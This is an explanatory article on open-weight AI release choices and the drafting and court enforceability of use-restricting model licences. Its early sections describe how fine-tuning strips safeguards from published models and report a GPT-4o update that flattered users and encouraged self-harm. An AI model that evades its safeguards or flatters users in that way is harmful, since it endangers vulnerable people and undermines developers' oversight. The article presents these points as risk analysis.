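# Ethical Use Restrictions and Security-Based Release Decisions for AI Models

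## Sharing a model while limiting its use

Ethical use restrictions and security-based release decisions are two ways for developers to share an AI model while limiting the harm that other people do with it. A developer using ethical restrictions gives everyone the model under a licence that forbids certain uses. Security-based decisions instead require the developer to estimate how much serious harm access to the model would allow, and to use that estimate to decide who may have it. The problem of misuse arises mostly with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because the same model can draft a contract, tutor a child or help to write malicious software, and its developer cannot know in advance which a given user intends.

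### What weights are and what their holder can do

The core of such a model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. A fairly short program combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and, after each batch, adjust the weights to bring the model's outputs a little closer to what the developer wants. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the result is a file. Meta's text model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*), or 405 gigabytes when rounded to one byte each. Either version fits on a cheap external hard drive.

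The developer can keep the file containing a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to the model). Users then have no access to the weights. If the developer instead publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it even if the licence restricts its use. A model is open source only if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, so an open-weight model whose licence bans some uses is not open source. Meta's Llama models are an example, since they come with restrictive licence conditions and without their training code.

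People who have the weights can run the model on their own machine, or a rented one, without sending anything to the developer. A hospital, for example, can use it on patient records that must not leave the building. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model. Some alterations need no new data, such as rounding the weights to save memory (quantisation), deleting some of them (pruning), or merging several models into one. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that such changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

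The most important alteration is fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training its existing weights further on new examples. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can use it to improve the model's command of that language, but others can use it to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. A few companies also offer fine-tuning on hosted models. Researchers have broken safeguards through those services, but the host can monitor the jobs that customers submit.

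Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Some are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running the model on their own hardware can leave them off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats every safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make the work burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once one capable team has stripped a model of its safeguards and posted the result, ordinary users can download it without needing the skill to do this themselves.

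Hardware requirements keep some people from using large models. According to Solaiman and colleagues, running Llama 3.1 405B requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, and full fine-tuning requires 3.25 terabytes of memory. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That is probably right for the very largest models, but people can also rent chips, and small models trained to imitate large ones can run on a personal computer.

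### Why publication is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository for models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

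*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 proposal for tiers of access to AI, lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. None of these measures works on a copy that somebody has downloaded.

Repositories can take a model down, which helps a little. Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. The French developer Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a network where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no one party controls distribution.

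A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw it once others have copies, so waiting keeps both options open. Users may see this permanence as an advantage, because a laboratory or firm with its own copy can keep using exactly the version it tested, whereas the host of a model can change or retire it without notice.

### The developer's dilemma

Publishing weights has large benefits, including some for safety. Some research into how models compute their answers requires the weights, which an API does not expose. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, independent safety researchers could study a system close to the best of its day. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about its model and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use.

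NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories including Meta and Microsoft, makes an economic argument based on competition, that open weights lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Many of the signatories have a financial interest in the argument because they sell chips, hosting or software for which free models create demand. Price data gives some support to the claim about costs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), reported from Hugging Face's autumn survey that the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat the hosted Claude Fable 5 on one narrow test, of web-page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output against $50.

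The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable strength. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety while the models' abilities were growing so fast.

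Much of the disagreement depends on how capable the model is. Few people would object to publishing a model too weak to be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for such models. If a model might guide a novice through a serious attack, the developer has to judge the danger before release, using imperfect tests, and can't recall the weights if that judgment is wrong.

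### Sorting uses or sorting recipients

Suppose a developer has trained a general text model that answers questions, drafts documents and writes code. The developer would like universities and small firms to have it, but fears that some people will use it to harass private individuals or break into computer networks.

Under an ethics-based limit, everyone can get the model, but some uses are forbidden. The developer publishes the weights under a use-restricting licence, which lets people copy and change the model but bans listed uses, in this case harassment and the creation of malware. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are the best-known family of such licences. They impose only a legal duty, so the weights work just as well for someone who breaks the terms.

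Some developers conclude that use restrictions are not worth the trouble. The Japanese language model LLM-jp-4 is published under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not ban particular uses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend misuse may ignore restrictions, while responsible users are still constrained by them. This is a serious objection, but it applies less to a company that wants to stay within the law than to an anonymous criminal. For harassment, it is also hard to see what a developer who publishes a model could use in place of licence terms. Harassment draws on the ability to write fluently, which every useful text model has, so no test could single out that ability as dangerous, and removing it would make the model useless.

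In a security-based release decision, the developer chooses who, if anyone, can have the model. The developer measures how much a text model would help someone break into a network, including after that person has fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests. If the model would help very little, the developer publishes the weights. If it would help a great deal, the developer can give it only to security firms it has checked, keep it on its own servers, or withhold it entirely.

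Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use this reasoning to define three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, and the developer releases the model in full. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in steps. In the red zone, the model has crossed a preset risk threshold, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends release. Z.AI took the yellow-zone approach with its own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access and an API, and finally it released the full weights.

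The two approaches overlap. Licence clauses and security tests both cover malware, and the developer in the example could forbid people to write it with the model and also measure how well the model writes it. Hosts commonly attach an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, to a service that they chose for security reasons. The approaches differ when somebody ignores the limit. A person who defies a licence already has the model, but anyone the developer has turned away must first find it, or something as good, elsewhere.

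### The main release options

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A gated download requires people to apply, or at least to identify themselves, before they receive the weights. A staged release gradually expands the group of people with access or makes stronger versions available. API-only access lets people send requests to the model without receiving the weights.

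| Option | What the developer can still see | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted weights | Download counts, and whatever users choose to make public | Its own offer of the file, but no existing copy |
| Weights under a use-restricting licence | The same | A violator's legal permission, if the licence provides for this, but not the violator's copy |
| Gated download | Who applied and who received the weights, but not what they do with them | Future approvals, but not copies already handed over |
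| Staged release | Use by the groups admitted so far, if they work on a hosted version | The next step, and any hosted access; nothing once the weights are public |
| API-only access | Requests, answers and accounts | Any user's access, the safeguards, the model version or the whole service |
| No release | Use by its own staff | Everything, including the decision not to release |

The options in the lower rows also have drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that hosting that lets a provider detect abuse may also expose users' requests to the provider. Users can still probe or bypass hosted safeguards. Keeping weights private works only as long as nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

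In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are hosted, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both indexes compare models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Based on these lags, a developer who withholds the weights of a leading model can expect open-weight models of similar general ability within months, unless other developers also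 withhold theirs.

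## How use-restricting licences work

A use-restricting licence lets a developer publish a model's weights without running servers or vetting users. The licence for StarCoder, a 2023 model that writes code, is a useful example because it is short and belongs to the OpenRAIL family. BigCode, the open research project behind StarCoder, wrote the licence to suit any machine-learning model and lets other developers reuse the text.

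### The grant and its condition

The licence first has each contributor to the model grant the user a perpetual, worldwide copyright licence, free of charge, to copy the model and to distribute it, modified or not. Each contributor also licenses any of their patents that the model would otherwise infringe. Users can sell what they build. These terms resemble those of Apache 2.0.

Paragraph 4 makes compliance with Attachment A, a list of forbidden uses, "a condition to the grants", and the user also agrees not to use the model for anything on the list. This wording is meant to give the developer two claims against a violator. One is for breach of contract, because the user broke a promise. The other is for copyright infringement, because the user copied the model without meeting the condition for permission to copy it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues,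 2022) describes both claims and warns that the owner must be prepared to pursue them in court or arbitration.

StarCoder's licence defines its terms broadly. "Use" includes running, fine-tuning and evaluating the model. "Modifications" include any new model made by transferring patterns from StarCoder's weights or output. In its FAQ, BigCode gives the example of a model trained on synthetic data from StarCoder, so a company can't avoid the terms by training a new model to imitate StarCoder. BigCode claims no rights in the code that StarCoder writes for a user, but the user may not use that code for a forbidden purpose. The licence doesn't cover the training data or the project's own source code, and BigCode released the source code under Apache 2.0.

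### Passing the restrictions on

Paragraph 5 of StarCoder's licence contains a flow-down clause to stop users from removing the restrictions by passing the model to somebody else. People may share StarCoder, or a modified version, under any licence that includes either paragraph 4 and Attachment A or similar terms that "accomplish the same purpose". They must also give recipients a copy of the original licence, keep the model's documentation, and document their changes to the same standard or better. Sharing includes offering the model through an API as well as passing on the file.

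In an example from BigCode's FAQ, a company fine-tunes StarCoder and sells the result as a coding assistant. The assistant counts as a modification, so the company must bind its customers to the restrictions. It can copy them into its terms of service or reword them to fit its existing contracts. It does not have to publish its modified weights or let customers redistribute them.

An earlier OpenRAIL licence from BigScience, the research collaboration that made the language model BLOOM, was stricter about form. Its use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing the model. BigCode's version lets companies reword the restrictions, but this leaves some uncertainty about whether a reworded list accomplishes the same purpose.

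The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares flow-down to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that anyone who distributes a modified program must do so under the same terms. The resemblance is only partial, because copyleft licences such as the GNU AGPL also require distributors to disclose their source code. OpenRAIL requires distributors to pass on the use restrictions but lets them keep everything else secret.

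In paragraph 7 of the licence, the licensor "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the terms. BigCode acknowledges in its FAQ that the model has no built-in mechanism for this, although anyone hosting it can revoke a customer's API key. For downloaded copies, the clause reserves a legal right but provides no means of exercising it. Earlier OpenRAIL licences also told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, in case a serious fault was found. Some developers feared that this would force them to adopt every update, even a worse one, and BigCode dropped the requirement.

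### What the names mean

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, sets two conditions for the RAIL name in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The licence must restrict how people use the material and require them to pass on at least those restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application or hosted service, M for a model and S for source code. They always appear in that order, so a licence restricting both a model and its source code is a RAIL-MS.

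The prefix "Open" means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it and anything they derive from it, as long as the new licence includes the restrictions. StarCoder's licence, for example, is an OpenRAIL-M. A licence that permits only research can be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL.

### What StarCoder's licence forbids

Attachment A has 14 clauses, lettered (a) to (n).

| Type of use | What the licence forbids |
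|---|---|
| Illegal acts | Any use that violates an applicable law (a); exploiting or harming minors (b) |
| Malware | Generating or spreading malware, or other content meant to harm electronic systems (c) |
| Deception | Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others (d); putting machine-generated material before the public without saying what it is (f); impersonating people to deceive (h) |
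| Attacks on individuals | Spreading personal information in order to harm others (e); intentionally defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing them (g) |
| Discrimination and exploitation | Discriminating by legally protected characteristics (l), or discriminating against or harming people because of their social behavior or personality (j); exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause harm (k) |
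| Medical advice | Advice, or interpretation of results, intended to replace a professional's (m) |
| Automated decisions | Fully automated decisions in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum (n); elsewhere, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations, unless the machine's role is disclosed (i) |

Most of these uses have little to do with writing code. BigCode included them because anyone can retrain an openly released model for other tasks. BigCode added the malware clause to the list it inherited from BigScience.

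Many of the clauses depend on the user's purpose, so the same false text may be permitted as satire but forbidden as a smear. Because the list has no clause on weapons, someone who used the model to design a biological weapon would violate it mainly through clause (a), by breaking the law.

Clause (a) also makes any violation of applicable law a breach of the licence, whatever that law is. In a country that criminalises insults to its ruler, a dissident who uses the model to draft a pamphlet insulting the ruler may breach the licence as well as the criminal code. In explaining the clause, BigCode addresses the opposite concern, that some countries lack laws against the listed harms. The other 13 clauses set a common minimum for those countries.

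### Three hard cases

Suppose a reporter uses a text model under these terms to draft a true story about a mayor who took bribes. Clause (d) doesn't apply, because it covers only false information. Clause (e) may apply, because the story identifies the mayor and the licence defines harm to include damage to reputation. The reporter can answer that her purpose is to inform the public, even though she knows the story will damage his reputation. Clause (g) is harder to satisfy, because a true statement can disparage someone, even though defamation normally requires a false one. The words "or otherwise harass" suggest that the drafters had harassment in mind, which would allow the story, but a literal reading would prohibit it. The mayor couldn't ordinarily enforce the licence himself, since that right belongs to the model's owner, but a cautious newspaper might still choose another model. If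 it used this one, clause (f) would also require it to tell readers that a machine had generated the text.

In the second case, a hospital hires a security firm to test its defences. The firm has the model write working ransomware and runs it on a copy of the hospital's network. Clause (c) bans generating malware, explicitly including ransomware. In its FAQ, BigCode follows the US standards agency NIST in treating intent to harm as part of the definition of malware, which would clear the firm. But the FAQ is not part of the licence, and the violation it describes is fine-tuning the model on known malicious code so that it can produce malware automatically, which a firm might do to make samples for training a malware detector.

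In the third case, an immigration agency has a model recommend a decision on every asylum claim, and an official confirms each one with a click. Clause (n) bans only "fully automated decision making", so the click may be enough to satisfy it, although it hardly helps the applicants. The same clause would prohibit a court from letting a model assign hearing rooms without human review, even though this would harm no one.

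In its FAQ, BigCode acknowledges the difficulty of finding a balance between restrictions that are too generic and ones so narrow that they miss harmful uses, and says its list does not cover everything. Users who think their case deserves an exception can ask the licensor for separate permission, which is more practical for a company with lawyers than for a reporter on deadline.

### The case for standard clauses

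The problem gets worse when every developer writes its own list. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) collected 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some restricted medical or military uses. The paper also drew on interviews with four people who had released prominent projects under such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another said that users struggle to tell one modified licence from another. Four interviews are weak evidence, but the differences in wording are easy to verify.

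Whether the reporter's story is allowed depends on the wording of each licence. BigScience's licence has the same ban on disparaging people as StarCoder's. The corresponding clause for Meta's Llama models covers harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, none of which describes an accurate news story. Google's policy for its earlier Gemma models bans "content that may harm or promote the harm of individuals", with hatred and bullying as examples, and doesn't mention intent. A newspaper would need a lawyer to tell it which of the three models it could use.

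McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which developers would start from a common core and add clauses from a shared library, much as authors choose among the Creative Commons licences. A medical project could then restrict medical uses without drafting new language. The researchers then built a licence generator with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. A follow-up study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), reports that people created 308 licences with it in 14 months.

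Some of the standard clauses are clearly better than StarCoder's. The mandatory medical clause permits clinical use with the necessary accreditation, and also allows for supervised research and oversight by medical professionals. But the mandatory clause on justice and asylum is too broad. It bans use "for purposes of administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes", and doesn't limit the ban to fully automated decisions. It therefore covers an official who approves everything with a click, but read literally, it also covers a charity that helps refugees fill in their forms. Shared wording makes licences easier to compare, but it still needs careful drafting.

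The optional clauses give some idea of which harms developers have in mind. A quarter of the generated licences banned intentionally misleading people, but only 13 or 14 per cent included either of the clauses on activities that risk death or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers find it harder to imagine a text model leading to such outcomes.

Vague rules can become clearer if the people who apply them publish their decisions. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found little sign of this among ten leading developers, using data from 2023. All ten published their forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

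### From software terms to BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

Commercial software licences have long restricted use to internal purposes or particular countries. Contractor and colleagues cite an earlier proposal from robot law for "ethical license terms" that would require default privacy settings and a kill switch. The RAIL Initiative began in 2019 and wrote its first licences for source code and end-user software.

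Contractor and colleagues, several of them members of the initiative, made the general case for these licences in a paper first circulated in 2020. By then, organisations had issued dozens of ethical guidelines for AI but relied on developers to police themselves, and legislation was slow. Developers who feared misuse had begun to withhold models. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of its text model GPT-2, and offered its successor, GPT-3, to researchers only through an API. The paper presents licensing as a less extreme option for people who want to share their work but object to some uses of it.

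It also argues that control matters most for models that are expensive to recreate, and notes that GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train. A restriction has some force when the alternative is to spend millions training a substitute, but much less when an equally good model is available without restrictions.

BigScience introduced a use-restricting licence in May 2022 for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights. The RAIL Initiative calls it the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model. BigScience based the restrictions partly on its own ethical charter and partly on the model's documented limitations, and said it did not aim to impose its values on users. It then adapted the licence into a general one, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M.

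The image generator Stable Diffusion followed in 2022 under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a variant that dropped two of BigScience's restrictions. Stable Diffusion probably did more than any other model to spread the licences. McDuff and colleagues classified restricted models by task in 2024 and found that text-to-image generation was the most common, which they attributed to Stable Diffusion.

### Llama's licence and its acceptable use policy

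Meta's Llama licences also forbid listed uses, but they are not OpenRAIL licences, because they add conditions unrelated to harm. The list is in a separate acceptable use policy, which the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates by reference, so breaching the policy breaches the licence. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* begins with illegal activity, including violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. Users also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. The Llama 2 list is longer than StarCoder's in some respects. For example, it restricts military uses and forbids failing to tell end users about a system's known dangers.

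The commercial terms in Meta's Llama licences protect its business position. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Llama 2's licence also prohibited using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta does not license the Llama 4 models that handle both images and text to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although they may use products that others have built with these models. The policy containing this restriction also gives an address for reporting violations.

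Meta keeps its use policies in separate documents and refers readers to the most recent copies online. This leaves some doubt about which version binds a person who downloaded a model under an earlier one. StarCoder's restrictions are instead fixed in an attachment distributed with the licence.

### Why these licences are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. A ban on automated asylum decisions discriminates against a field of endeavour, however good the reasons for it, and Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans discriminates against persons. The free-software movement has a similar rule, as the first of its four freedoms is the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

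BigCode and the RAIL Initiative both say that their licences are not open source, but argue that they are open in a looser sense because anyone can get the model for free, modify it and sell the result. France's PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage".

Open-source developers object to use restrictions on practical grounds as well as on principle. A typical software product combines many components from different authors. If each component came with its own list of forbidden uses, the product would have to comply with all of them, and McDuff and colleagues expect that this would usually mean the strictest combination. They also point out that the GPL, a widely used copyleft licence, may prevent developers from releasing work that depends on GPL code under an OpenRAIL licence. Standard clauses would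 make the lists easier to combine, but would not satisfy developers who believe that freedom of use should have no exceptions.

Companies also worry about these licences. In *License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, Asaf-Yehudai told the makers of a chat model derived from a BigCode model that, as he understood from lawyers, its licence could limit commercial use. He suggested switching to MIT or Apache terms. A team member replied that they had to keep the OpenRAIL licence because the base model carried it. OpenRAIL permits commercial use, so unfamiliarity was at least part of the deterrent.

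### How many models carry them

By January 2024, 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, according to the first study by McDuff and colleagues. That was 24 per cent of all repositories with a licence, up from 1 per cent in September 2022, and only Apache 2.0 was more common. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, because many of the most popular models did not use them.

The later study covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1 per cent had RAIL licences and 61.5 per cent had open-source licences. RAIL's share had halved in little more than a year, even though the later study used a looser definition of RAIL that included other licences with use restrictions. The researchers describe continued growth, which is correct for the number of RAIL-licensed models, about 78,000 in the later study.

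Neither count measures how many developers independently chose to restrict uses. The flow-down clause requires anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion to keep the restrictions, so one popular model can lead to thousands of restricted repositories. The counts also don't measure whether users follow the restrictions.

### The leading models of 2026

Several prominent developers have moved away from use restrictions. DeepSeek published its V3 model with a list of forbidden uses but later released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Stable Diffusion moved from its original licence to an open-source one and later back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes to developers' uncertainty about clauses that nobody had standardised or tested in court.

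Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to earlier Gemma models, work much like an OpenRAIL licence. They incorporate a prohibited use policy, require distributors to pass it on as an enforceable term, and reserve Google's right to restrict use remotely. If Google terminates the agreement over a breach, the user must delete every copy. In April 2026, when people had already downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead. Google says in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

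Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models, mostly don't include lists of forbidden uses in their licences. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks unusual model licences, noted in July 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen models used Apache 2.0 and Z.AI's used MIT. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires users to obey applicable laws but has no list of forbidden uses. Its other conditions are commercial: a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Mistral also set a revenue limit for its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025, refusing the licence to any company with monthly revenue above $20 million.

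Llama 4 is the main exception among well-known models, and it is no longer Meta's newest work. The menu beside Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists Llama 4 as the latest Llama, alongside a newer family called Muse. However, the law firm Cooley reports in *Unlocking the Weights*, a client briefing from August 2026, that open-weight licences are increasingly customised. It warns companies to look for limits on commercial use and on training competing models, as well as for forbidden uses.

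Competition probably explains much of the retreat. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability now that the model had real rivals, because the licence was just restrictive enough to make someone choose another model. A developer who forbids certain uses loses some of the customers who dislike legal uncertainty, and anyone planning a forbidden use can take a comparable model from a competitor. Terms that charge large hosting companies bring in revenue to offset the lost users, whereas a ban on harassment benefits people who are not party to the licence.

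## Whether the restrictions can be enforced in court

A developer who publishes weights keeps no technical control over them, so enforcing a use restriction against an unwilling user ultimately means suing. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a text model under terms like StarCoder's. A public relations firm in the United States downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on news articles and generates hundreds of false stories about a client's competitor, a regional bank, which loses depositors as a result. The firm has broken the ban on spreading verifiably false information to harm others, and it doesn't deny the facts.

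The developer can claim copyright infringement, breach of contract, or both. Copyright is the stronger claim because it binds everybody, while a contract binds only the parties to it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Henderson and the Stanford law professor Lemley, is the most detailed assessment of these claims. They expect most suits over open-weight licences to fail, though not all for the same reason.

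### Copyright in the weights

The developer must first show that it owns a copyright in the weights. American law protects only works with a human author. Under guidance issued in March 2023, the US Copyright Office will not register a poem or picture that a machine produced from a prompt alone, because the prompt resembles instructions to a commissioned artist and the machine determines how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley argue that the same reasoning applies to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers.

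Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Courts have relied on this to deny protection to the purely functional parts of software, as in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The same reasoning could apply to model weights, which do little except specify a calculation.

The developer's best reply is to compare weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. People can't easily read object code either, yet a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it can infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike object code, are not translated from source code or anything else a person wrote.

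The developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to a telephone directory because its compiler had shown no creativity in choosing or arranging the entries. Automatically filtering a copy of the public web may not be creative enough either. The argument could also help the authors and newspapers who are suing AI companies for copying their work, because it depends on the weights being a compressed store of the training data.

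Copyright probably protects the short program that runs the model. But many other programs can load the same weights, so the firm can use one of those instead. If the developer made its format incompatible with them, somebody could write a substitute. The Supreme Court accepted a similar reimplementation as fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021).

All these precedents concern pictures, directories or ordinary software, so the conclusion about weights is a prediction, though a plausible one. A court impressed by the cost and skill of training might see more human authorship than Henderson and Lemley do. Outside court, Meta sent copyright takedown requests in 2023 to people who hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

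### A condition or a promise

Even if the judge decides that copyright protects the weights, the licence allowed the firm to copy them when it downloaded the model. The developer must therefore show that this permission depended on obeying the ban. American law calls a term that limits the permission itself a condition, and a user who breaks one may be infringing copyright. If the ban is instead a covenant, which is a promise that accompanies the permission, breaking it is only a breach of contract.

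StarCoder's licence calls compliance a condition, and *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) explains the choice of word. Katzer had copied parts of a free program for controlling model railways and left out the credits and notices that its licence required. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements were enforceable copyright conditions.

Calling a use restriction a condition of the licence may not be enough to make breaking it copyright infringement. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held that breaking a term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked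 into infringement by prohibiting it in a licence condition.

A use-restricting licence tries to do almost exactly that. The terms in *Jacobsen* governed how people copied and changed the program, whereas a ban on false stories governs what the firm does with text after the model has produced it. The developer could answer that the firm also fine-tuned the model, and that making an altered version is one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights. That argument might work if the firm fine-tuned the model specifically to write smears, but it would not help against a firm that ran the published version unchanged.

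### Accepting the terms

If the copyright claim fails, the developer can still sue for breach of contract, provided the firm agreed to one. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit distinguished "clickwrap" terms, which bind users because they must click to accept them, from "browsewrap" terms, which only appear on a site and do not bind visitors. Notices beside a sign-in button fall between the two. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, require people to click to accept their terms before downloading weights from their official repositories. A firm that got the model there would have trouble denying that it agreed.

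Many copies of a model come from someone other than its developer. People re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a public web page running a Stability AI model with no link to any terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California refused to apply Meta's terms to a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in. A firm that took weights from an unlabelled copy could make a similar argument. If a licence file was in the same folder as the weights, the developer could reply that any business building on a model would look for one, although the firm would not have clicked to accept it.

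### When the model came through an intermediary

Suppose the firm bought a writing assistant from a software vendor that built it on the developer's model. The vendor complied fully with the flow-down clause by including the use restrictions in its own terms of sale. The firm then has a contract with the vendor but may have none with the developer.

The lawyer Kate Downing identified this gap in 2023 in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. The firm broke a promise it made to the vendor, not to the developer. The vendor kept its promise to the developer by passing the terms on, and has little reason to sue a paying customer. The developer could argue that the vendor and the firm made their contract partly for the developer's benefit, but courts usually want clear evidence that the parties meant to let an outsider enforce it.

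Some open-source licences avoid the problem. Version 3 of the GPL, for example, automatically gives everyone who receives a program a licence from its original authors, even if someone else passed it on. It is less clear who can enforce OpenRAIL restrictions, because distributors can write their own terms. This uncertainty would matter less if copyright clearly protected weights, because the developer could then sue the firm for infringement without a contract.

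Downing describes two fixes. One is a commercial chain of liability, in which each distributor is liable to its supplier for what its customers do. A distributor would then have a reason to enforce the terms, since it would pay if a customer broke them. To protect itself, it would have to know who its customers were and check how they used the model, perhaps by inspecting confidential work. A volunteer who posts a compressed version of a model for strangers to download could hardly accept such liability, so free redistribution would mostly stop.

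The other repair is for the developer to license every user directly. Anyone passing on a copy would have to send the recipient to the developer to accept the terms. The developer would then have a contract with each lawful user, and a register of everyone using the model lawfully, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Distributors would lose the freedom to relicense that separates OpenRAIL from the more restrictive RAIL licences. Someone who used a leaked copy would still not have agreed to the terms. Because both repairs give up much of what makes an open release useful, Downing advises developers worried about misuse not to publish.

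The gap is even wider for text the model generates. If the firm hires a freelancer who uses the model to produce stories and sells them to the firm, the firm receives only text. Developers generally claim no ownership of a model's output, and no terms are attached to it. Henderson and Lemley think the developer might have a claim against the freelancer, either for sharing the text in breach of the terms or for working with the firm to break them. The firm never agreed to the terms, so the developer could not enforce them against it under contract law.

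### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

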